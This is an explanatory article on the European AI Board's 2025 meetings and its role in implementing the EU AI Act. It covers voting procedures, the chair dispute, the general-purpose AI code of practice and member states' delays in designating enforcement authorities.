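# The European AI Board's 2025 Meetings and the Implementation of the AI Act

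## How the AI Board works and what it publishes

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and the European Commission's *AI Act* page describes it as the "first-ever legal framework on AI". The Act sorts uses of AI by risk. Article 5 bans some practices, such as social scoring. AI systems count as high-risk if they are for listed sensitive uses, such as recruitment, or are part of regulated products, such as medical devices. Providers of high-risk systems must meet detailed safety and documentation requirements. Separate rules cover general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and serve as the base for many products, including chatbots.

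These rules start at different times. Under the early 2025 timetable, the first bans applied from 2 February 2025. The obligations of GPAI providers would apply from 2 August 2025, which was also the deadline for every member state to designate its national authorities. Most of the remaining rules, including those for high-risk systems in the listed uses, would apply from 2 August 2026, and those for high-risk AI in regulated products a year later. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk dates.

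The EU and its member states share enforcement of the AI Act. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose AI (GPAI) models. Member states enforce most of the rest through national competent authorities. Market surveillance authorities check AI systems on the market, while notifying authorities approve and monitor the "notified bodies" that assess certain high-risk systems before sale.

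The European Artificial Intelligence Board, or AI Board, connects the two levels. It has one representative per member state under Article 65 of the Act. According to the European Commission's *Article 65*, each representative is also the country's single contact point for the Board and must have the power to promote consistency among national authorities. Article 66 lists the Board's tasks, which include helping national authorities coordinate, sharing expertise, and issuing recommendations and written opinions on how to apply the Act. The Board cannot fine a company or take a product off the market, and its advice does not bind the Commission. Its influence comes mostly from its membership, since the governments represented on it have to make the Act work. The Board has a slightly larger role in codes of practice, where it assesses, alongside the Commission, whether a code is adequate.

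### Votes, consensus and silence

The Board held its first official meeting on 10 September 2024, according to the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Board kicks off work on uptake of AI* (2024). Under the rules of procedure that the European Artificial Intelligence Board (2024) adopted that month, each member state has one vote. The AI Office attends and provides the secretariat but has no vote. Members aim for consensus, and the chair can declare a document adopted without a formal vote unless a member objects. Any member can insist on a formal vote, in which case the proposal needs a simple majority of the Board's members, or 14 of 27. Changing the rules of procedure takes two thirds, or 18 states, as Article 65 requires.

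The simple majority is a majority of all members, not just those present, so a state that abstains or is absent has the same effect on the result as one that votes against.

The Board can adopt a document between meetings through a written procedure, which the chair and the AI Office can propose. They may first invite comments on the draft, in which case members get at least 14 days. For the vote, the AI Office sends out the document with a deadline of at least five working days. A simple majority decides, with no option to adopt by consensus, and a state that does not answer in time counts as agreeing.

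Silence counts as agreement in the written procedure, so a document can pass even if 13 members object and the other 14 do not reply. In a meeting, a proposal with 13 votes in favour and 14 abstentions fails. A simple majority of members can end the written procedure and send the question to a meeting, but this requires 14 governments to act within the deadline. Without a comment round, the procedure can be over in about a week, which gives little time to a ministry that has to consult several others. A written decision is consent under the rules, but it is weaker evidence of active support than a vote in a meeting.

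The AI Office also has more influence than its lack of a vote suggests. It drafts the agenda in consultation with the chair, sends out the papers (normally seven days ahead, three in urgent cases) and writes the minutes. Member states have some ways to limit this influence. Three of them can make a reasoned request for an agenda item, which the AI Office "should" then add, and members can change the agenda when adopting it at the start of a meeting. A simple majority can also have a meeting convened. Even so, several members asked at the March 2025 meeting for more consultation of member states and longer consultation periods, according to the minutes (European Commission, *AI Board meeting*, 2025).

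### The four meetings of 2025

The rules require the Board to meet at least twice a year. The European Commission's page about the Board lists four meetings for 2025, the third to the sixth in the Board's history. Poland held the chair in the first half of the year and Denmark in the second. In the table, "planned" marks an item for which the only evidence is an agenda or announcement from before the meeting.

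| Date | Chair | Main agenda items | Recorded decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 March | Poland | National governance plans; the Commission's AI strategy; upcoming guidelines and the draft GPAI code; technical briefing on recent AI developments; compliance support | Joint communication and compliance measures; terms of reference for "phase II" sub-groups; a new sub-group to review the rules of procedure; an observer for the sub-group on regulatory sandboxes |
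| 30 June | Poland | Technical standards (planned); follow-up to the AI Continent Action Plan (planned) | None traced |
| 24 October | Denmark | Apply AI Strategy (planned); implementation of the AI Act (planned); presentation by Ukraine, a new observer | None traced |
| 4 December | Denmark | Future of the rotating chair | Extension of the rotation to Cyprus's term |

Both June items come from the March minutes. Members had agreed to put standardisation on the next agenda as a separate item and to return to the AI Continent Action Plan, the Commission's programme for building up Europe's AI industry, which it was due to adopt in April. The June meeting probably covered both, but the March minutes show only what members intended to discuss. At least one participant has published an account of the October meeting. A week afterwards, Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation reported in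 *Ukraine joins the European AI Board* (2025) that its delegation had presented the country's progress towards its own AI law.

### Reading the notices and the minutes

The Commission publishes a short notice on its website for most meetings. Some of these notices are easy to misread because they went out before the meeting was over. The October 2025 notice is dated 21 October, three days before members met, so it can only describe what was planned. The March notice appeared during the meeting. Its Slovenian version, the European Commission's *Odbor za umetno inteligenco se sestaja na tretji seji*, describes the morning's strategy debate and roundtable in the past tense, but says the decisions on communication and compliance support are expected that afternoon.

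According to the minutes, the afternoon decisions went through, so the notice was right about them. But the notice omits the creation of a sub-group to review the rules of procedure and the European Parliament's request for an observer seat. Those were the day's most important items for anyone interested in how the Board governs itself.

The dates and wording of other notices also need careful reading. The European Commission's *Second meeting of the AI Board* (2024) is dated 9 December 2024 but describes a meeting of 10 December in the past tense, presumably because someone updated the text later. The announcement of the first meeting counts the Commission among the Board's high-level representatives, although only member states are members under the rules of procedure.

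Minutes are the better source. Under the rules, they are to be "meaningful and complete", and the AI Office has to produce them within 30 days, under the chair's responsibility. The minutes of the March meeting are dated 23 April, exactly on the deadline. Their attendance list names 26 member states, all except Romania, and every decision they record was made by consensus, without a formal vote.

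The minutes do not give the position of any individual government. They attribute views to "AI Board members" or "several AI Board members", and a reader cannot tell whether "several" means three states or fifteen. This was partly a choice. At the end of the March meeting, one member made suggestions about the level of detail in the minutes, and the members agreed that anyone who wants a position on record should say so explicitly while speaking. The absence of a recorded objection is therefore poor evidence that nobody objected. Statements that members "welcomed" the AI Office's progress also call for some caution because the AI Office wrote the draft minutes, although members have seven days to request corrections.

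Readers can look for the Board's minutes in the Commission's register of expert groups, where the Board is group 3966, according to a European Commission page from March 2025. The rules require the AI Office to publish agendas, participants and minutes, with redactions where confidentiality requires them. For 2025, searches turn up only the March minutes. Those for June, October and December may well exist, and anyone can request them under the EU's general regulation on access to documents. Without them, accounts of the three later meetings have to rely on the Commission's notices, participants such as Ukraine, and the press.

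The list of meetings leaves out some of the Board's decisions. The Commission's page on the Board also carries documents that the Board has endorsed, including its assessment that the code of practice for GPAI models is adequate. That assessment was the Board's most consequential act of the year, and it dates from 1 August 2025, when no meeting took place.

### Sub-groups and observers

Sub-groups do much of the detailed work, examining specific issues and reporting to the Board. The AI Office chairs them, though members may elect one of their own as co-chair. Member states can send technical specialists in place of their Board representatives.

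At its first meeting in September 2024, the Board agreed to set up these groups in phases. It adopted the first terms of reference that December and those for phase II in March 2025. By then, all the groups in both phases were meeting regularly. They included a steering group on GPAI and a group on regulatory sandboxes, the supervised environments in which companies can test AI systems before release. In June 2025, a group on AI innovation discussed an OECD progress report on the EU's coordinated plan for AI, and the OECD took delegates' feedback into account in the final version.

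Phase III brought in the two standing sub-groups that Article 65 requires, one for market surveillance authorities and one for notifying authorities. On 28 July 2025, the AI Office sent governments a letter, the European Commission's *Member States’ nominations for ‘Phase III’ AI Board sub-groups* (2025), asking them to name their representatives by 15 September. It advised countries that had not finished designating their authorities to nominate someone provisionally from the prospective ones. The letter went out five days before the legal deadline for designation, so the AI Office evidently expected some states to miss that deadline.

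Unlike the other groups, the market surveillance group also serves as the "administrative cooperation group" that EU product law prescribes for national inspectors. In that role, it can adopt recommendations independently of the Board, and its meetings are open only to market surveillance authorities and the Commission, so even the Board's regular observers may be excluded.

The Board can also add groups outside the phases. When the Commission began work on guidelines and a code of practice for transparent AI systems, the Board decided to create a sub-group on transparency. The European Commission's *Member States nominations for AI Board sub group on transparency* (2025), a letter from the AI Office, gave governments until 15 October to nominate experts for a first meeting on 23 October. Some sub-group work later appears under the Board's name. The European Commission's *Seventh AI Board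 meeting* (2026) notes that members endorsed three sub-group reports on 20 March 2026, probably the three on technical standards now on the Commission's page.

Observers may speak at meetings but not vote, and the chair can exclude them from particular items if members request it. The rules give observer seats to Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU institutions. The AI Office can admit other countries if the Board and the Commission's services agree. Ukraine asked to be admitted in March 2025 and first attended in October. Moldova followed in September 2026, according to The Watcher Post's *AI Board, focus su AI Act e cybersecurity* (2026).

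The secretariats of two European Parliament committees, Internal Market and Consumer Protection (IMCO) and Civil Liberties (LIBE), asked to become observers to the Board. In March 2025 the members discussed the request and postponed it for further analysis. At the same meeting they admitted the European Forum for Innovation Facilitators to the sandbox sub-group by consensus, so their hesitation was not about new observers in general. No public record of a later answer has been found. The Commission's page names no parliamentary observer, but it also omits Ukraine and Moldova, so the Parliament's absence from the list is weak evidence that it was not admitted.

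Members of the European Parliament have other ways to follow the Act's implementation. They run their own working group, and the Parliament records that Lucilla Sioli, the director of the AI Office, presented the Digital Omnibus to it. This gives them access to the Commission's account, but not to what governments tell each other in the Board.

### The dispute over the chair

The Board's longest-running argument about its own organisation was over who should lead it. The chair approves shortened deadlines for papers, can have a meeting convened, declares consensus and is responsible for the minutes. Article 65 leaves the selection procedure and the length of the mandate to the rules of procedure. The 2024 rules rotated the chair every six months among Hungary, Poland and Denmark until the end of 2025, in the same order as the presidency of the Council of the EU, and required the Board to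 agree on a permanent procedure by 1 January 2026.

Work on a replacement began in March 2025, when a representative unnamed in the minutes proposed the sub-group to review the rules. By about the start of October, an elected chair looked likely. The regulatory news service MLex reported in *EU AI regulators’ body set to change leadership structure to elected head* that the change would come in early 2026. On 4 November, Bertuzzi (2025), citing internal documents, reported in *EU AI regulators' body set for staged reform* that it was still undecided how long an elected chair would serve and how often the mandate could be renewed. A first election in December still seemed possible.

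Governments failed to agree in time on how to change the rules on the Board's rotating leadership. On 25 November, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU's AI regulatory body set to retain rotating leadership model until mid-2026* that the Board would instead decide on 4 December whether to keep the rotation for another six months. The Board kept it, and Cyprus chaired the March 2026 meeting.

The two-thirds threshold may help to explain the failure, since ten states can block any change to the rules. There were also real grounds for disagreement. Rotation gives the chair to the government leading the member states' legislative negotiations at the time. At the March 2026 meeting, for example, the Cypriot presidency both chaired the Board and briefed it on the Council's talks about amending the AI Act. An elected chair would separate the two roles and could stay long enough to finish a piece of work,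 but the post would no longer pass automatically to every country in turn.

The extension was meant to last until June 2026, but the rotation continued after that. Ireland chaired the meetings of 17 September, where the Board's organisation was again on the agenda, and 18 November. According to the European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026), members at the November meeting endorsed new rules of procedure under which the Board elects its chair for two years. The endorsement came more than ten months after the original deadline. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, names Jean Carberry as the chair in November. The Board will first use the new rules at its next meeting, which the Commission expects in early March 2027.

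## Advising on guidelines and assessing the general-purpose AI code

The Board only advises on the Commission's guidelines for interpreting the AI Act, but it makes its own assessment of codes of practice. Article 56 requires both the AI Office and the Board to assess whether a code covers the obligations of general-purpose AI providers, publish the result, and regularly evaluate whether the code is meeting its objectives (Taylor Wessing, 2025).

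The AI Office's assessment of the code carried more legal weight than the Board's. If no code was ready by 2 August 2025, or if the AI Office found the code inadequate, Article 56 allowed the Commission to set common rules through implementing acts. The article mentions only the AI Office's judgement, so a negative assessment from the Board would not by itself have given the Commission this power. It would still have been a serious problem for the Commission, because companies would have had little reason to sign a code that governments had publicly called inadequate.

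Governments have a stronger veto outside the Board. The Commission can go beyond assessing a code's adequacy and approve it through an implementing act, which gives the code general validity across the EU. A committee of national experts can reject such an act by qualified majority (Marcelin and Apraxine, 2025, *The European Union's AI code of practice*).

### The February 2025 guidelines

The Commission's first two sets of guidelines under the Act covered prohibited practices and the definition of an AI system. The Board discussed both at the end of its meeting on 10 December 2024. The Commission published them on 4 and 6 February 2025, just after the first bans began to apply.

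The guidelines on prohibited practices explain each ban in Article 5, with examples of what it does and does not cover. Article 5 bans AI that infers people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. Under the guidelines, a call centre may not use voice recognition to track its employees' anger, but this ban does not stop it from tracking its customers' anger.

The other set of guidelines breaks the Act's definition of an AI system into seven elements. Inference is the element that most distinguishes AI from ordinary software. It means that the system works out from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. Software that only carries out rules written entirely by people falls outside the definition, and so outside the Act's rules for AI systems. Neither set is binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively.

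The Board's contribution to either text is unclear. The December notice does not say whether members were given drafts, and the Commission's list of documents endorsed by the Board includes no opinion on the guidelines. In March 2025 the AI Office reported to members on the versions published in February. It planned an online briefing on their content for 28 April, nearly twelve weeks after the first set came out. The briefing could help national officials apply the guidelines, but it was too late to influence their wording.

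### The complaint about consultation

In March 2025, several members asked for more and longer consultation. They made the request under an agenda item that covered almost all of the AI Office's work, including the February guidelines, the GPAI code and future guidance on high-risk systems. The European Commission's minutes do not record which document prompted the request.

The AI Office published the third draft of the general-purpose AI (GPAI) code on 11 March and asked for written comments by 30 March, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025). That gave ministries 19 days to respond to a long technical text, and the Board met only six days before the deadline. However, government representatives were also among the roughly 1,000 participants in the drafting process, and the Commission had promised them a separate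 workshop in the Board's steering group on GPAI.

The minutes record no direct answer from the Commission. The follow-up to the agenda item consisted of two online briefings. The one on 3 April, for the Board and its GPAI steering group, covered the third draft of the code, and the one on 28 April covered the February guidelines. The first may have been the workshop that the Commission had already announced, and it took place four days after the deadline for written comments. The briefings gave members more explanation but not a longer consultation period.

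### Drafting the GPAI code

Thirteen independent experts chosen by the Commission wrote the code. Marcelin and Apraxine, writing for the European Parliament's research service, date the start of drafting to July 2024, two months before the Board first met. Nearly 1,400 participants took part in the first round. The experts briefed the Board on their progress at its December 2024 meeting, nine days before the second draft came out.

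The code had to turn broad legal duties into specific measures, and the people affected wanted different things. For example, the Act requires GPAI providers to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law but does not specify the technical steps. Rights-holders wanted strict measures on the use of their works for training, while model providers wanted more freedom. The final code commits signatories to respect robots.txt files, which tell web crawlers which parts of a site to avoid, and other suitable machine-readable signals. Rights-holders argued that robots.txt gave them too few options because its designers did not have AI training in mind. But Marcelin and Apraxine point out that rights-holders had not agreed among themselves on a replacement.

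The third draft contained 18 commitments. Two, on transparency and copyright, applied to all GPAI providers. The other 16, on safety and security, applied only to providers of models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable models, whose failures or misuse could do large-scale harm.

Board members welcomed the progress and the recent changes in this draft, according to the March minutes. But Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice* reports on a letter to the Commission from seven members of the European Parliament who had been lead negotiators on the Act for their political groups. They objected that assessing and mitigating various risks to fundamental rights and democracy had become "suddenly entirely voluntary". The minutes do not show whether any government shared this concern.

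The Act required the code to be ready by 2 May 2025, but the drafters missed that date. When the Board met on 30 June, the final text was still unpublished, and the obligations it was supposed to explain would apply in less than five weeks. Members may well have discussed the delay, but no public account of the meeting mentions it.

The final version, published on 10 July, has 12 commitments and 40 measures in three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters correspond to Article 53 of the Act, which applies to all GPAI providers, and the safety and security chapter corresponds to Article 55, which applies to models with systemic risk. The drop from 18 commitments to 12 does not necessarily mean the code became weaker, since one commitment can contain many measures. Some technology companies said that parts of the code went beyond the Act, while others saw it as an improvement on earlier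 drafts. Civil society groups and rights-holders also saw improvements but remained dissatisfied.

### The assessment of 1 August 2025

On 1 August, one day before the GPAI obligations began to apply, the Commission and the Board declared the code adequate in separate documents. The Commission concluded in its opinion that the code meets the requirements of Articles 53 and 55, according to CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance*. The European Commission's page on the Board summarises the joint conclusion that the code is "an adequate voluntary tool" for providers to demonstrate compliance.

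An adequacy assessment determines only whether the code covers the obligations in the Act. It does not establish that the measures will work or that any particular signatory is following them. It is also separate from approval by implementing act, which would give the code general validity. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2025) wrote that the Commission had confirmed the code's "formal approval" on 1 August, but that month Marcelin and Apraxine still described approval by implementing act as something the Commission might do later.

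The Commission said in July that signatories could use the code to demonstrate compliance once the member states and the Commission had endorsed it. After 1 August, a company that signed and followed the code could expect less paperwork and more legal certainty than one that had to prove compliance another way.

Public summaries of the Board's assessment give its conclusion but don't mention a vote count, reservations by individual governments, or how the Board adopted the assessment. The Commission lists no Board meeting between 30 June and 24 October, which suggests that the Board used the written procedure, where silence counts as agreement. No source confirms this, so the following calculation only illustrates how the timing could have worked.

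If the AI Office had sent members a draft assessment on Thursday 10 July, the day the code came out, the minimum comment period of 14 days would have ended on Thursday 24 July. A vote opened that day would have run for at least five working days, from Friday 25 July to Thursday 31 July, and the Board could have announced the result on 1 August.

There was just enough time for the full procedure, but only if the AI Office had the draft assessment ready when the code was published and needed no time to revise it after the comments. Skipping the optional comment round would have made the schedule much easier to meet. The European Artificial Intelligence Board could also have met virtually, since its rules in principle require only ten days' notice for a virtual meeting, but the Commission's list shows none.

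Whichever procedure the Board used, governments had at most 22 days to assess the final code after its publication. They knew the earlier drafts and may have seen the final text before the public did, but this was still not the longer consultation that several of them had asked for in March. The approaching deadline also made the code harder to reject, because a refusal in late July would have left companies facing new legal obligations with no agreed way to show that they were meeting them.

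### What began on 2 August 2025

Since 2 August 2025, anyone who places a new GPAI model on the EU market has had to draw up technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content used for training. Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate their models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and ensure cybersecurity.

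The Commission published the template for the training summary on 24 July 2025, according to Skadden's *EU's General-Purpose AI Obligations Are Now in Force, With New Guidance* (2025). It had originally planned to adopt the template in the second quarter, after discussing it with national representatives in a Board sub-group.

The guidelines on GPAI models, published on 18 July, explain who has obligations under the AI Act, while the code suggests how providers can meet them. According to the law firm BCLP, the guidelines were meant to settle what counts as a GPAI model, which models pose a systemic risk, and who the provider is.

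The guidelines use computing power as a rough test of whether a model is general-purpose. A model generally qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) and it can generate text, speech, images or video. The Act itself sets the threshold for presuming systemic risk a hundred times higher, at 10^25 operations. Deciding who counts as a provider is difficult when a company modifies somebody else's model. Under the guidelines, the company generally becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Most businesses that adapt an existing model for their own purposes use far less than that.

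The obligations took effect a year before the AI Office could enforce them. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), the rules become enforceable one year after they start to apply for new models and two years after for existing ones. This gives the following dates:

| Model placed on the EU market | Obligations apply from | AI Office can enforce from |
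|---|---|---|
| On or after 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2026 |
| Before 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2027 |

Enforcement includes the power to demand information, evaluate a model and impose fines of up to 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In July 2025 the Commission suggested that the code might not apply until the end of that year.

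Without the threat of fines, the first visible test of the code was how many companies signed it. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), 26 companies had signed the full code by 4 August 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright obligations. Meta, which develops the Llama models, refused to sign. It was still bound by the Act, but its refusal meant that the AI Office could not judge every major provider against the code.

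The Board returned to the subject on 24 October, according to a Commission text republished by ERTICO, a European partnership for transport technology. The text, written in the past tense rather than as an advance notice, reports that members received an update on the first months of the GPAI rules, but it gives no details. The update cannot have included any fines, because the AI Office could not yet impose them. It might have covered the signatures, companies' questions or the AI Office's early contacts with providers.

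The Board's duty to evaluate the code continues after the adequacy assessment. Much of the practical follow-up takes place between the AI Office and the companies, in a taskforce of signatories. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports that at the taskforce's fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, the AI Office discussed how information on how people use models in practice could improve risk assessments. The documents on the Commission's page about the Board include no later evaluation of the code, so there is little evidence of whether governments still think it works.

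### The code on AI-generated content

In autumn 2025, work began on a second code, about marking and labelling content made with AI. It supports Article 50 of the Act, which requires providers of generative AI systems to mark their output in a machine-readable way, so that software can detect that it was made with AI. Those who use such systems must disclose deepfakes and certain AI-generated texts on matters of public interest.

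This time the Board had a dedicated sub-group on transparency from early on. On 4 September 2025, the AI Office invited participants to join the drafting, seven weeks before the sub-group's planned first meeting. In *Member States' nominations AI Board sub-group on transparency*, Sioli (2025) asked each government for a technical expert and a substitute. The letter is dated 24 September, but Sioli signed it electronically only on 3 October, so governments again had to move quickly to meet the nomination deadline twelve days later.

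Member states commented through the Board, and the experts took their comments into account in the second draft, which they presented to members on 20 March 2026. The Commission published the final code on 10 June. The Board reviewed it at its meeting the next day, according to Digital Watch's *EU AI Board reviews AI Act implementation and tech sovereignty agenda*. The Commission issued a favourable opinion on 8 July and the Board followed on 9 July, according to the law firm Reed Smith. In its assessment, the Board pointed to eight commitments covering providers and users of generative AI, according to European Outdoor Group's *EC unveils final Code of Practice on AI-generated content*.

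| | GPAI code | Code on AI-generated content |
|---|---|---|
| Final text published | 10 July 2025 | 10 June 2026 |
| Board meeting before the assessment | None after publication | 11 June 2026 |
| Commission's opinion | 1 August 2025 | 8 July 2026 |
| Board's assessment | 1 August 2025 | 9 July 2026 |
| Obligations begin to apply | 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2026 |

The second assessment also falls on a day without a listed Board meeting, so the Board may have used the written procedure both times. The second time, however, members could discuss the final text in person, and they had 29 days between publication and assessment instead of 22. A full comment round and vote would have fitted with about a week to spare. Companies also had more than three weeks between the Board's assessment and the start of the obligations, compared with a single day in 2025.

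## Coordinating the national authorities

Article 70 of the AI Act required every member state to designate at least one notifying authority and at least one market surveillance authority by 2 August 2025. Each state also had to name a market surveillance authority as its single point of contact and publish contact details. Article 99 required governments to notify the European Commission of their rules on penalties by the same date.

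On 25 June, Roberto Viola, the head of the European Commission department that includes the AI Office, reminded governments of these duties in a letter titled *National implementation of the Artificial Intelligence Act*. He also asked each state for the report it owed on its authorities' money and staff, and whether they had enough. He asked governments whose laws would not be ready in time to list the remaining steps and give an expected adoption date.

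### What the authorities do

Notifying authorities approve testing and certification organisations, called notified bodies, and leave the testing of AI systems to them. Marcelin (2026), in *Enforcement of the AI Act*, notes that a notified body must be independent of both the provider and the operator of the system it assesses. According to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that keeps a list of national authorities, the only high-risk systems that need this outside assessment are certain biometric systems and AI in products that already need a third-party check under EU product law.

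Market surveillance authorities can demand a provider's documentation, data sets and source code, request corrections and impose fines, according to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*. They also accept complaints from any person or company with grounds to believe that someone has broken the Act.

A state without a notifying authority cannot approve notified bodies, so its manufacturers have to find a notified body abroad. If many states are late, the few existing bodies could become a bottleneck. In a state without a market surveillance authority, the rules still apply, but nobody in the country can enforce them against most AI systems. An employee whose company uses a banned emotion recognition system, for example, may have nowhere to complain. The AI Office has a complaint tool, but only for systems it supervises. According to EUbusiness' *EU starts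 to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026), these are systems whose provider also made the underlying GPAI model, and systems built into very large online platforms or search engines.

Such gaps can exist even in a country that has designated authorities. Denmark designated its authorities in 2025, but when the Act's transparency rules took effect on 2 August 2026, its government had not settled who would supervise them, the Danish newspaper B.T. reported in *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026). A bill on supervision had lapsed because of the March election, and the ministry hoped to reintroduce it in the next parliamentary year. Johan Busse, chair of Denmark's Data Ethics Council, said people who found an unlabelled deepfake had no real way to complain. The business association Dansk Industri objected that companies could not postpone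 their own compliance and should have an authority to turn to for guidance.

### The March 2025 round table

The Board discussed these preparations at its March 2025 meeting, starting with the results of a European Commission survey of national plans. The AI Office promised members a summary of the results, but the summary does not appear to be public, so the Commission's minutes are the main evidence of what governments said.

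Members said they lacked resources and had difficulty finding technical experts. An authority with the right to inspect source code needs people who can understand it, and has to compete with technology companies to hire them. Several members asked the Commission to explain the rules on notifying authorities and notified bodies. Several also stressed that implementation depended on harmonised standards, which were late.

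Members also wanted to coordinate penalties more closely. Article 99 sets maximum fines but leaves the detailed rules to each state, so a company could pay much more for a breach in one country than for the same breach in another. This would give companies a reason to prefer the more lenient country.

The AI Office agreed to work on guidance about notifying authorities, notified bodies and penalties. The closest public follow-up is the annex to Viola's June letter, which is headed "Practical guidance" but is mostly a questionnaire. Governments had to explain how their notifying authorities would avoid conflicts of interest and separate the staff who assess a certification organisation from those who decide whether to approve it. They also had to show that the authorities had enough competent staff.

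Ministries could see from these questions what the Commission would look for, but the questions came less than six weeks before the deadline. The annex gives no advice on how notified bodies should conduct assessments. Its only questions on penalties concern the name of the national law and, if parliament has not passed it, its progress. This falls well short of the common approach members had requested, and no fuller guidance on penalties or notified bodies appears to have come out in 2025.

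### How many states designated their authorities

The Future of Life Institute calls a state's position "clear" only if the state has designated both a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority. On 17 June 2026, more than ten months after the deadline, nine states met this test: Cyprus, Denmark, Finland, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Lithuania, Malta and Slovenia. Another 12 had "partial clarity", which can mean a pending bill, an announcement or only one appointed authority. The remaining six (Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia and Greece) had designated neither.

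No equally precise count is available for 2025, but the institute gives dates for some of the national laws. These allow a rough reconstruction using the same definition:

| Date | States with both authorities | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | 1 to 6 | Reconstruction from the dates of national laws |
| 31 December 2025 | 5 to 8 | Reconstruction from the dates of national laws |
| 17 June 2026 | 9 | Future of Life Institute's count |

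Denmark is the only country on the list that certainly met the August 2025 deadline, because its law entered into force that day. Italy followed in October, Slovenia in November and Finland on 1 January 2026, all after the deadline. Hungary and Ireland had also acted by the end of 2025, so at least five countries had done so by then. Those two may have met the August deadline, as may Cyprus, Lithuania and Malta, for which the list gives no dates.

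After the deadline, 31 organisations said in an open letter on the website of epicenter.works, a digital rights group, that "almost no Member State has fulfilled these critical obligations". They were campaigning for strict enforcement and gave no figure in that passage. The range for August fits their complaint, since even the highest estimate in the table leaves 21 states late.

Counts of contact points are easier to find but measure something else. Euronews (2025) reported that by mid-September 2025 the Commission had published contact points for seven countries: Cyprus, Ireland, Latvia, Lithuania, Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain. Marcelin counted eight in March 2026, with Italy added. Three of the eight (Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain) carried a note that the national decision still awaited final adoption.

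The Commission's list of contact points does not reliably show which states have working authorities. In spring 2026 it still showed no contact point for Denmark, Finland, Hungary or Malta, although all four had designated their authorities, according to the Future of Life Institute. It did show one for Latvia, where the institute found only recommendations in a ministry report.

Much of the delay came from passing national legislation. Germany's cabinet adopted its bill in February 2026, the Dutch government published a draft in April, and the lower house of Poland's parliament passed its law on 11 June. By contrast, all 27 states have named the authorities that protect fundamental rights under Article 77 of the Act. That was probably easier because governments could mostly list existing bodies, while market surveillance authorities often need new legal powers.

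### One regulator or many

Cyprus chose a centralised model. Its Commissioner of Communications is the notifying authority, the market surveillance authority and the single point of contact. Companies and citizens have one place to go, and the state has to build only one team of AI specialists. But a communications regulator may know little about medical devices or banking.

Ireland divided the work among 15 existing market surveillance bodies and four notifying authorities, including the health products regulator. This lets companies deal with a regulator that already knows their industry, but it spreads scarce AI expertise more thinly, and the 15 bodies may interpret the same rule differently. Ireland therefore planned a national AI Office to coordinate them, separate from the Commission's office of the same name. According to The Irish Times' *Government appoints chairwoman and board of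 new AI body* (2026), the government had appointed the national office's leadership by early August 2026.

The Act pushes states towards the Irish model. By default, the regulators that already supervise a product also supervise the AI in it, and financial supervisors do the same for banks and insurers. In his letter, Viola asked any state that departed from these defaults to justify its choice and explain how it would coordinate with the regulators concerned.

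*Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?*, a mapping by the Irish research centre ADAPT, classes 67% of the jurisdictions it covers as "federated", meaning that several sector regulators share enforcement. That figure depends on how the mapping classifies countries. For example, it counts Italy as federated, although the Future of Life Institute lists only one Italian market surveillance authority, the National Cybersecurity Agency, and one notifying authority.

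### Help agreed through the Board

In March 2025 the Board agreed on joint measures to publicise the AI Act and help companies comply with it. The AI Office had proposed them after a technical briefing. Several members wanted the future national authorities to have a central role and called for the Act to be interpreted uniformly across the EU. This was difficult to arrange because most of those authorities did not exist yet.

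As a first step, the AI Office was to ask each government for a national contact point. The minutes mention these contacts only in connection with the joint measures, so they were probably officials for communication and compliance support. They are easy to confuse with the single points of contact under Article 70, which must be market surveillance authorities. The minutes do not include the agreement's text, and it is hard to tell how much of the agreement governments carried out.

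The Commission provided the most visible help for companies through its AI Act Service Desk, which answers questions about the Act and has a website with the official text article by article. Promoting the desk was among the priorities the Commission presented to the Board in October 2025, according to the text that ERTICO (2025) republished. It is unclear whether the desk resulted from the March agreement. Companies in late states can ask the desk questions, but it cannot investigate a complaint or approve a notified body.

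At the same October meeting, members compared their progress and difficulties in applying the Act and discussed what support from the Commission could speed up national work. The published text does not name any late member states or set a new target date. No comparable information on national implementation has appeared for the December meeting.

The Board reviewed implementation again on 11 June 2026, according to Digital Watch. Six days later, the Future of Life Institute still listed 18 states without both authorities. Uuk reports that in November members discussed how they were handling market surveillance, prohibited practices, regulatory sandboxes and AI literacy (the duty of organisations to build their staff's understanding of AI).

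### Pressure on late states

The Board can ask governments that are late in designating their authorities to explain the delay, help them learn from others, and issue a recommendation or written opinion, but it cannot force them to act. Even a critical recommendation would have been hard to pass by a formal vote in June 2026. It needed 14 votes, and only nine states had designated both authorities, so at least five late states would have had to support it. The Board is better at helping governments solve shared problems than at disciplining its members.

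Only the Commission can open infringement proceedings. It first sends a letter of formal notice, and the government usually has two months to reply. If the reply is unsatisfactory, the Commission can issue a reasoned opinion and then take the state to the Court of Justice, which can eventually impose financial penalties. The Commission warned on its page on market surveillance authorities that it "may launch" such a procedure against states that missed the August 2025 deadline. The 31 organisations urged the Commission to use the measures available to it.

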